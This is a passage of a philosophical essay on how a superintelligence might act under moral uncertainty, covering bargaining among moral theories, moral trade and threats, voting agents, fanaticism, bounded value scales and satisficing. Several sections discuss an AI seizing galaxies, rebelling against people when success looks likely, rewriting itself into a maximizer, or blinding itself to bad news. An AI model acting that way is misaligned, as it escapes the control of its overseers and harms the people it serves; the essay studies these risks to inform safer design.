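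The Nash approach does better when a good compromise is available. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if the disagreement point is zero for both theories, the Nash approach chooses the third option whenever credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. MEC would also choose it if the two scales were comparable. At 80% credence, MEC would instead choose the first theory's favourite, while the Nash product is largest for a mixture that gives two-thirds weight to the compromise and one-third to that favourite.

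### Theories as property owners

In another version, *Torn Up*, from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025), Jane is about to give away her fortune. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If *d*% of the money goes to deworming, the expected score is 260 + 0.8*d*, so under MEC she should give it all to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split it 60–40. The philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, seem to follow a similar policy.

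Kaczmarek and colleagues build on this intuition with a theory in which each moral theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources, in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares individually or contract with each other. Two representatives sign a contract only if both prefer it to spending separately, so proportional division is the disagreement point. In *Torn Up* they have nothing to trade, so Jane splits the money.

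Proportional division can be absurd, as the case *Mining Safari* shows. Water is rising in two mineshafts, one holding ten giraffes and the other twenty canaries. The agent gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Blocking one shaft with bricks saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. Dividing the bricks between the shafts, as proportional division recommends, kills them all, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries.

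Since the agent can't usefully divide the bricks, a lottery gives each representative a 50% chance of deciding. If each would save the animals it favours, Singer's representative expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 and Kagan's expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to block neither shaft, they get 18 and 9. (Kaczmarek and colleagues' table has 16 and 8, which doesn't match the number of survivors but leads to the same conclusion.) So they make the agreement, and the agent blocks neither shaft, which both theories consider second best.

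In *Procreation*, Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. The representative of total utilitarianism would fund a fertility programme and the representative of anti-natalism a contraception programme, and the two would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good under both theories. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and nets, the score is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* under total utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* under anti-natalism. Splitting the money evenly between fertility and contraception scores 0 under both theories, while spending it all on nets scores 3 under both and maximizes the product of their gains.

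A superintelligence could face something like *Procreation* if it had credence in both hedonism and negative utilitarianism. Suppose the hedonist representative fills its galaxies with minds that are mostly blissful but occasionally in pain, while the negative utilitarian leaves its own galaxies empty but still objects to the pain in the hedonist's. The negative utilitarian could give the hedonist some empty galaxies in return for a promise to create only minds that never suffer, and both would gain.

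Some choices allow no such deal. If someone has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% that she shouldn't, the lottery version gives a 10% chance that she pushes him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable. They also offer a version in which she takes the option the lottery would be most likely to choose. This avoids the gamble but brings back majority rule wherever the representatives can't make a deal.

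### Seats, copies and the disagreement point

Proportional division gives a seat to every theory with any credence, and in a large universe even a tiny share of the resources is a large amount. If there were a hundred billion galaxies, the representative of a theory with a credence of one in a billion would control a hundred of them. If the theory implied that suffering is good, its representative could fill those galaxies with torture, or demand large concessions from the others in return for not doing so. MEC handles this case better, provided the theory doesn't assign enormous stakes to its view, because the other theories' objections would easily outweigh it in every galaxy. Designers could exclude such theories, but then they would be deciding for themselves which moral views count.

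Other theories can't take part in the bargain because the Nash formula requires each theory to score a gamble by its expected value. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, points out that this excludes theories that give extra weight to the worst possible result, as well as some duty-based theories. He also finds that cautious theories do worse under the formula. Suppose the theory with 60% credence values a share by its square root. It then regards a guaranteed 36% share as equal to a 60% chance of getting everything, so it will accept less than 60% to avoid the lottery. If the lottery is the disagreement point, the theory's share falls from 60% to 50%.

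Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the result of the original formula. If hedonism has 60% credence, two versions with 30% each have the same effect as one, since *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.6. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't use credences as exponents, because credence already determines how much each representative owns. They say the difference is unimportant for their purposes, but it means that splitting a theory can change the result. Two hedonist representatives with half the property each would count as two bargainers and get a better deal than one representative with all of it.

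The disagreement point matters even more. Consider again the machine with 100 units of resources, 10% credence in hedonism and 90% in a pluralist theory. Besides hedonium and human communities, it can make mixed lives that achieve 60% of the possible value per unit on hedonism and 80% on the pluralist theory. Here is what the bargain would be under three disagreement points, with Kaczmarek and colleagues' formula in the last row and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's in the others:

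| If there is no agreement | Communities | Mixed lives | Value achieved on hedonism | Value achieved on the pluralist theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets the worst available result | 50 | 50 | 30% | 90% |
| The world stays as it is, worth 50% on the pluralist theory and nothing on hedonism | 75 | 25 | 15% | 95% |
| Each representative spends its own share | 67 | 33 | 20% | 93% |

No hedonium appears in any row, which is encouraging. But hedonism's result varies by a factor of two between rows, even though the credences and options are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that there isn't obviously any fact about what would happen if imaginary bargainers failed to agree, and they propose choosing whichever disagreement point gives sensible verdicts. Kaczmarek and colleagues justify their disagreement point by an analogy with property, but that analogy is also a choice, and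 designers who chose a different one would get a different outcome.

### One large bargain or many small ones

Bargaining can also give different answers when the agent groups her decisions differently. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view:

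| Choice | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she considers the decisions together, she follows each theory on the issue that matters most under it, so she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. If she takes the decisions one at a time, there is nothing to trade, so she flips a coin for each. Her choices have an expected score of 0 on each theory instead of 9. MEC doesn't have this problem.

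Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should. People can't plan the rest of their lives all at once, which keeps the bargain to a manageable size. A superintelligence might be able to plan everything at once, and on this principle a single bargain among its moral theories would cover the whole future, based on its credences at the time.

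Voting has a related fault, which Newberry and Ord take from the study of elections. Suppose three theories have equal credence. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A parliament that compared the options in pairs could move from C to B to A and back to C without settling on one. Newberry and Ord think this kind of inconsistency is almost unavoidable for a method that resists fanaticism, unless the method rules out risks worth taking.

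Resisting fanaticism also means ignoring some stakes that seem to matter. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and she likes meat only slightly more than vegetables. Most people would tell her to skip the meat. But if she considers this choice alone, with the worst result for each theory as the disagreement point, the Nash approach has her eat meat with 60% probability. The approach can reflect that this choice matters more than others under one theory, but only if the bargain also covers those other choices.

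Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, when value is linear, the formula ranks a 60–40 budget split equally with a lottery that gives one cause a 60% chance of getting everything. People who want to split their donations rarely think a weighted coin would do as well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC, and that the best case for disagreeing concerns fanaticism. They may be right about someone deciding how to spend a charity's budget. But a superintelligence would face extreme stakes in nearly every important choice, so resistance to fanaticism should matter much more for it. Its designers could also answer the lottery objection by telling it to prefer a guaranteed split.

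### Deals about the size of the universe

Wei Dai has raised a stranger difficulty, which *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates. Suppose a parliament has equal numbers of total utilitarian and common-sense delegates, who don't yet know whether the universe contains one unit of resources or a million and think the two are equally likely. The utilitarians offer to give up their entire 50% say in the small universe if their say in the large one rises from 50% to 60%. In expectation, they lose a quarter of a unit and gain 50,000. The common-sense delegates care equally about their say in either universe, so they accept the trade, which gives them 50 percentage points more say in the small universe and 10 fewer in the large one.

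If the universe then turns out to be the small one, the utilitarians have no say left. Our universe seems small compared with what might have existed, so a total utilitarian might conclude that she should act as if her side had made this deal, and leave our universe to other theories. Dai allows that a utilitarian may not accept this argument. She could object that nobody ever made the deal, but the delegates and the date of their first meeting are imaginary too. A parliament that met before learning the size of the universe would divide it differently from one that met afterwards, and the method doesn't specify which to imagine.

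### Trades between real groups

Moral trade is the same kind of bargain between actual people. In an example from *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to donate 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Both think the world is better as a result. Ord notes that real trades, unlike bargains under moral uncertainty, have a default outcome that will happen if the parties don't agree.

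The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his promise and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which even Paul may not know. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two parties against each other and send the money to charities instead. It closed before arranging any trades, probably for legal reasons.

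People may be more willing to make such deals than their rarity suggests. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were open to such trades over party politics, and smaller majorities over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest. Saying yes in a survey is easy, but Pelc also describes trades that have happened. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon, and more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

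Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in Forethought's essay that superintelligence could make these trades much easier by making contracts impossible to break and searching for deals that people would never find. In their main example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a small group are total utilitarians. The majority get the Milky Way and the utilitarians get all the other galaxies. Each group ends up with nearly the best future it can imagine, even if the utilitarians began with little power.

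The division of galaxies is the same as Bostrom's, with a preserve in the Milky Way, but the reason for it is different. A hedonist who created the preserve as a favour would be acting against her own theory, whereas in the trade she gives up one galaxy to get a hundred billion that she wouldn't otherwise have had. The deal works because a single galaxy almost fully satisfies the majority's view.

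Two groups whose views are both linear have much less to offer each other. They can gain if some use of resources is good on both views, such as a society that is both blissful and wise. But if each view's most efficient source of value is very specific, a mixture will probably be no better for either group than using its own share separately. Groups with similar views can even have less to trade than groups with dissimilar ones. For example, two people who care about worship but believe in different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. So if the correct view is linear, how valuable the future is depends mainly on how much that view's supporters own before trading starts.

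### Threats

People who can make deals can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that little has been written publicly about them because learning about threats can make them more likely.

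Even rare threats could destroy most of the gains from trade if people carry them out. Suppose a unit of resources used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used for happiness does good. If 99% of the universe is used for happiness and 1% for carrying out threats, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Without threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except the linear ones. With threats, they think such a future is likely only if value has a ceiling, a surplus of good can make up for bad, and bad things don't count for much more than good ones.

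People with the right values might also be the least willing to threaten anyone. They could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous groups, even if those groups never carried out a threat.

Under the Nash formula, a bad enough disagreement outcome can distort a bargain. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores two options 1 and 0, and a theory with 1% credence scores them 0 and 1. If disagreement would be worth −1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the product is largest when the second theory gets its way completely. This is because the first theory gains at least 1,000 over disagreement with either option, and getting its preferred one only raises that gain to 1,001.

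Designers of an imaginary parliament can rule out threats by choosing a milder disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues do this by assuming that, without a contract, each representative would spend its share on what its own theory recommends and not on what the others most fear. Assuming this doesn't stop real groups from making threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats even if this requires sacrifices, but they aren't sure that groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

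## AI systems given several moral theories, or none

Moral parliaments have mostly been thought experiments, but a few researchers have built programs that work in a similar way. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained simple agents to choose actions by a vote among moral theories. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to maximize a single reward. These agents had a separate reward for each theory, and the designers fixed the credence in each theory in advance.

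The agents act in small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley moves one square at a time towards a group of people. The agent can do nothing, or it can walk to a switch and send the trolley down a side track, where the trolley hits one bystander. Other versions add a large man the agent can push in front of the trolley, or a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people. The utilitarian reward counts everyone who comes to harm. The reward for deontology, a family of theories that judge acts by rules, counts only the harm the agent causes.

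### Voting in a trolley world

Ecoffet and Lehman compared two voting methods. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes. At every step, each program votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. The programs train against each other, ideally until none could do better by voting differently. This method is different from the Nash bargaining formula. Variance voting is the variance normalization that MacAskill and colleagues recommend, extended to a series of decisions. It prevents tactical voting because it calculates votes directly from each theory's scores.

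With Nash voting, the theory with more credence won the basic trolley problem however many people were on the main track. Neither program had a later decision to save votes for, so both used all their votes. When each run contained two trolley problems, and the programs didn't know how many lives the second would involve, they held back votes in a low-stakes first problem, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes. A superintelligence deciding once how to use the universe would be in the same position as the agent facing a single trolley problem.

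Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In one version, the agent can push the man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. The table gives the scores for a group of ten, then rescales them so that both theories have the same spread. For simplicity, the spread comes from this choice alone, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average it over all the situations an agent meets.

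| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Rescaled utilitarianism | Rescaled deontology | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

No theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but it wins whenever credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. Agents that used variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly similar. Agents that used Nash voting almost never did, unless the programs had trained without information about which theory they were competing against.

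Variance voting had a different fault, which the doomsday action exposed. Both theories rank doomsday last, so adding it should make no difference. But it scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so it widens the spread of utilitarian scores far more, and normalizing by that spread shrinks every other difference between them. In the basic problem with ten people on the main track, again using the spread from this choice alone, the agent pulls the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 77%. A superintelligence would always have doomsday options, including many that no human has thought of, and these could determine how much weight each theory gets when it compares all its other options.

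Some such fault is unavoidable in any voting rule that doesn't use chance. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such a rule must either let one voter decide everything, sometimes pick an option that all the voters think worse than another, or let an unwanted option change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting can pick an option that every theory ranks below another. They also raise the untested possibility of a kind of threat inside a single machine, in which one program might steer the agent into situations where the stakes are high under a rival theory, so that the rival's program runs out of votes.

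Good results from agents like these are weak evidence that a method would be safe in a superintelligence. The agents didn't have to understand ethics, because the designers supplied every score. Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that a realistic version would need software that recognises such things as bodily harm, emotional reactions and broken laws. The agents also couldn't create new minds, which is where the theories disagree most. Failures are more informative, because a voting rule that goes wrong with three options and two perfectly specified theories would still go wrong if a more intelligent agent followed it.

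### The firefighting robot

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies MEC with an imaginary robot in a burning building. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are inside. The robot has time for only one room.

| Room | Utilitarianism (99% credence) | Deontology (1% credence) | Expected score |
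|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in the theory that recommends going left. The large numbers stand for a near-absolute duty to save someone in immediate danger. If the designers had divided them by 1,000, the robot would have gone left.

Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition of fanaticism for such methods. A method is fanatical at level *k* if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, one can add theories with a combined credence of at most *k* that alone determine the ranking. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small, and propose two replacements. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. A weighted median takes the middle score. Both the median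 and a 10% trim at each end make the robot go left. Trimming prevents any group of theories from determining the ranking alone if their combined credence is no larger than the trimmed share, and the median does the same for any group with less than half the credence.

The median's drawback is that a theory with 51% credence decides everything, however much is at stake on the others. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise, but then a small change in credence can change how a machine with vast resources uses all of them. In the earlier example, the machine has 100 units of resources, a unit of hedonium is worth 20 on hedonism, and a unit of human communities is worth 2 on a pluralist theory. If the machine trims 10% and has 10% credence in hedonism, it ignores hedonism and gives everything to the communities. At 11% credence, hedonism survives the trimming, and the machine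 turns everything into hedonium.

Their argument is also partly about democracy. They mostly treat credence as the share of people who support a theory, and they doubt that a society would accept a robot that ignored 99% of its members. This is a strong objection to using MEC to represent a public, but it is weaker when credence means the probability that a theory is true, since a 1% chance of a terrible wrong can be a good reason to act differently.

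*Accounting for Context* places the same robot in a hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin that might save many diabetics, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. But it has little time and a small computer, so it can't reliably predict how long the blockade will last. The paper therefore multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when the robot evaluates the left room. That gives 0.06 against 0.4, or about 13% and 87% after rescaling. For the right room, where the result is easy to predict, the credences stay at 60% and 40%.

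Using different credences for different actions can lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism score the left room 1 and 4, and the right room 0 and 3. Both score the left room one point higher. If their credences are 60% and 40% for the left room but 13% and 87% for the right, the left room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes right.

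*Accounting for Context* treats this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In its example, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to selective departments. The comparison seems to count against the method, because the departmental figures were better evidence about bias than the overall ones, which were misleading. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the two theories when they agree. It would be simpler to keep the credences fixed and let a doubtful forecast lower the expected benefit of saving the insulin, since the robot's weak computer is no evidence that utilitarianism is false.

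These adjustments would also give much less protection with a superintelligence. If it could predict the blockade well, the multiplier would rise from 0.1 towards 1, and utilitarianism's weight would return towards 60%. The paper also recommends trusting rules less in situations that the rule-makers didn't foresee, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. A superintelligence that was remaking the world would face mostly unforeseen situations. Uncertainty about distant consequences would still count against utilitarianism, but a better forecaster would have less of it. The method would therefore make a powerful robot less cautious than a weak one and freer to calculate, as in Hare's account of the archangel.

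### From score tables to language models

A real system would have to work out what each theory implies from a description of the situation. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) tried this with language models in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. They trained separate versions of one model on examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements, then rescaled the outputs and combined them with MEC. They weighted the three theories equally because a survey had found roughly equal support for each family among philosophers. The combined judgements agreed to some extent with common-sense morality, and the results suggested that they were at least as appropriate as those of existing methods.

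The training data are the weak point. People without special training in ethics wrote the examples, and for the utilitarian set they judged only the wellbeing of the person in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the "utilitarian" model therefore learned a different theory. This mistake does little harm in a program that ranks everyday actions, but in a powerful maximizer a small error of this kind could destroy most of the value.

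Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that machine-ethics systems with several theories usually end up applying only one to each decision. That is true of the agents that used Nash voting, but not of those that used variance voting. His example is a care-home resident with severe cognitive impairment who violently resists essential treatment. Yaacov thinks a good response would combine minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance, and that a robot would find it only by adjusting several moral perspectives to one another.

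He also objects to adding up scores, because a system may have misunderstood the situation it is scoring. Further thought can reveal facts that change which considerations matter, and weights learned beforehand won't reflect those facts. His alternative is a system that argues in ordinary language and rejects positions below a minimum moral standard. This is only a proposal so far, and someone would still have to set the standard, but people could at least read the system's arguments.

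### Written guidance without a single theory

Leading developers organise their guidance around several values instead of one theory. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote it around five values, which ask a model to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency, and show care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover.

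The five values don't have equal standing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which ones apply, and users and developers can direct a model only within boundaries OpenAI sets. In an earlier explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

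Anthropic gives its model, Claude, more of a moral character. When it announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, the company said it wanted a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that could handle real decisions, including under "moral uncertainty and disagreement". Anthropic is asking Claude for skill in judgement rather than giving it a formula. The constitution also ranks safety above ethics in general, where safety means not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct the model.

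Both companies forbid their models from doing some things. Claude's constitution includes hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Last year's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) began with "red-line principles" and called human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission. The current version keeps firm safety boundaries. These limits work like side constraints, so a model isn't supposed to break one even if given a clever argument that doing so would do more good.

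A list of values without weights gives a model no total to maximize, which removes the most direct route to a universe of hedonium. But the model still has to choose when the values conflict, and its training determines the choice where the document doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the spec gives the least guidance where moral theories disagree. Developers also wrote these documents for assistants that people can still correct, not to specify a superintelligence's final goals.

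## Objectives that can be satisfied or that stop short of the best

Neither Claude's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model to maximize anything. Someone writing a precise final goal for a superintelligence could try to avoid maximization too. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a powerful AI asked to paint one car pink. It should paint the car and stop, without filling galaxies with pink cars or working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

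People often confuse three designs meant to make a machine that can be satisfied or that stops short of the best option. The first caps the machine's score, so extra resources eventually add almost nothing to it. The second leaves the score uncapped but lets the machine choose any option that scores well enough. The third limits how hard the machine searches for high scores.

### A ceiling on value

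A value scale is bounded if it has a ceiling that no amount of resources can pass. A simple example is

*v*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1)

where *x* is the number of galaxies the machine uses for whatever its theory calls good. One galaxy is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and a thousand are worth 0.999. No number of galaxies is worth 1.

Suppose people let the machine have nine galaxies. It could instead try to seize a thousand, but would end up with none if it failed. If value were linear in galaxies, trying would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of success was above 0.9%. With the ceiling, the chance has to be above about 90.1%. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to place diminishing value on additional resources in this way. Such a system would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing.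 If its goals turned out to be bad, people could often pay it not to rebel.

Putting a ceiling on a machine's objective deters it from rebelling only while a rebellion would probably fail. If the machine had a 95% chance of success, it would try to seize a thousand galaxies even with the ceiling, and a superintelligence might have better odds than that.

A goal that the machine can fully achieve has a similar problem. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Arbital points out that a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance. If the machine can always raise the probability slightly by using a little more energy, it will use all the energy it can get. A hedonist machine whose goal was just ten galaxies of hedonium could do the same. Once it was 99.9% sure of keeping them, it might seize the neighbouring galaxies as a buffer to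 reach 99.99%. That would add only 0.0009 to its expected score, but nothing in its goal counts against the seizure.

Designers could add a small second goal that counts against taking the buffer. If leaving other galaxies to their inhabitants were worth 0.001 on the same scale, the buffer would no longer be worth taking. A ceiling can make such a goal very effective because the machine has so little left to gain from its main one. A ceiling alone is much less effective, and designers still have to think of everything that needs protecting.

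### Reckless or timid

The best argument for a ceiling is that it prevents fanaticism. Without one, a machine that maximizes expected value would keep accepting bets that multiply the prize by ten at a 0.1% risk of losing everything. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), the devil offers a dying person one such bet after another, starting from a guaranteed extra year of happy life. Each bet looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night.

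Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for comparing risky prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of some much larger finite good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, sometimes no finite increase in a prize makes up for an arbitrarily slight fall in its probability. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

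The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a sure payoff. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize makes up for any slight fall in probability, so a finite series of such exchanges leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

A machine that maximizes expected value has transitive preferences, so it must be reckless or timid. If its value scale has no ceiling, it is reckless. For any payoff and any positive probability *p*, some prize is more than 1/*p* times as valuable, and the machine prefers a chance *p* of that prize to the payoff. If the scale has a ceiling, the machine is timid and eventually refuses the devil's offers. Suppose it values *t* happy years at *t*/(*t* + 1,000). It accepts six exchanges, which give it a 99.4% chance of a million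 years, and refuses the seventh. No finite number of years would change its decision, because a million years is already worth 0.999001, and a further 0.1% risk would reduce even a prize at the ceiling of 1 to 0.999.

Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is more troubling than it first appears. In one example, a raffle ticket gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the prize so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the rare one to 998. With each change, a winning ticket almost always saves ten times as many people, and at worst one fewer. After a thousand changes, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can rank this below the original ticket, so it must reject at least one of the changes.

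Like the Saturation View, timidity makes choices depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy holds so many happy people that the world is already within 10^−15 of the ceiling, and that otherwise the universe is empty. One act has a probability of 10^−13 of creating an equally large population here, and works only if the distant galaxy is empty. A second act would create a trillion times as many people, and works whenever the distant galaxy is full. The first act raises expected value by about 10^−13 and the second by at most half of 10^−15. A machine with this ceiling would choose the first, even though the second is five trillion times as likely to work and would create far more happy people.

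Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. A superintelligence that followed such a theory and gave a probability of 10^−30 to a physical theory allowing infinite happiness could use all the resources within its reach to pursue that possibility.

Other ways of avoiding recklessness don't work well either. In the best-known theory that gives extra weight to bad results, a large enough prize still outweighs any fixed adjustment to its probability. A rule that ignores all very improbable outcomes might ignore the prospect of ten happy years, because those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each extremely improbable. Beckstead and Thomas repair this rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends of the range, except to break ties. But a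 machine that ignored the worst 0.1% in this way would accept a one in 2,000 chance of destroying everything in return for slightly better normal results.

For a machine that nobody can correct, timidity seems to me the smaller danger. A timid machine makes its strangest choices when the world is already near the limit on goodness, whereas a reckless one might sacrifice a good world for a tiny chance of a far better one. Suffering is the difficult case because Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than a limit on goodness, since another year of agony doesn't seem less bad because many came before it. A machine with a limit only on goodness could still sacrifice everything to avoid a tiny risk of enough suffering.

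### Accepting anything good enough

The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if its results are good enough, in 1984. He argued that choosing a worse option can be reasonable even when the better one would require no sacrifice.

In 2006 Ben Bradley objected that such a rule also permits people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Suppose saving 999 people is good enough, and 1,000 people are about to be rescued. The rule would permit a bystander to stop one of the rescues and let that person die, because the result would still be good enough. A superintelligence could do this on a much larger scale. If its threshold were a trillion happy people and humanity were on course for two trillion, it could prevent half of those lives and still comply with the rule.

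Some defenders of satisficing therefore limit the effort that morality can demand and require people to do as much good as they can with that effort. This rules out Sophie's sabotage if leaving the rescuers alone takes no more effort than sabotaging them. The approach is much less useful for a machine, which has no willpower to exhaust. Either the limit on effort would never apply and the machine would have to maximize, or the limit would have to be on something else, such as computation.

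A satisficing rule also doesn't determine which acceptable option the machine takes. If any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable, so is a plan with a 99.999999% chance that uses up the galaxy. The machine might choose a more modest plan, but the rule gives it no reason to.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer that can modify itself may have a reason to become a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected value, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected value is at least as high when a maximizer makes the choices. If the target is hard to reach and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach it.

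A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 at once, or refuse them and get 10 later. If she stays a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which isn't enough. If she becomes a maximizer, she will wait for the 10 and can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she turns herself into one.

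Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss, as other commenters noted, but the only acceptable strategy in this game is the one a maximizer would follow. Another reply is to cap the number of paperclips that count, so that 10 are worth no more than 9. Sally then gains nothing by rewriting herself. But an agent with a capped score still maximizes that score, so it has a reason to keep making its success more certain.

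The two designs also respond differently to gambles. A plan with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips produces 10 paperclips in expectation. A satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips could accept this plan, even though it would almost certainly produce none. A satisficing rule alone therefore doesn't prevent fanaticism. An agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth would much rather make 9 for sure.

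A satisficer could also reach its target by building a separate machine to gather resources, and that machine might keep gathering them after the target was met. Requiring that expected value never fall below the target again does not help either. Armstrong replied to a commenter that an AI with this requirement would blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

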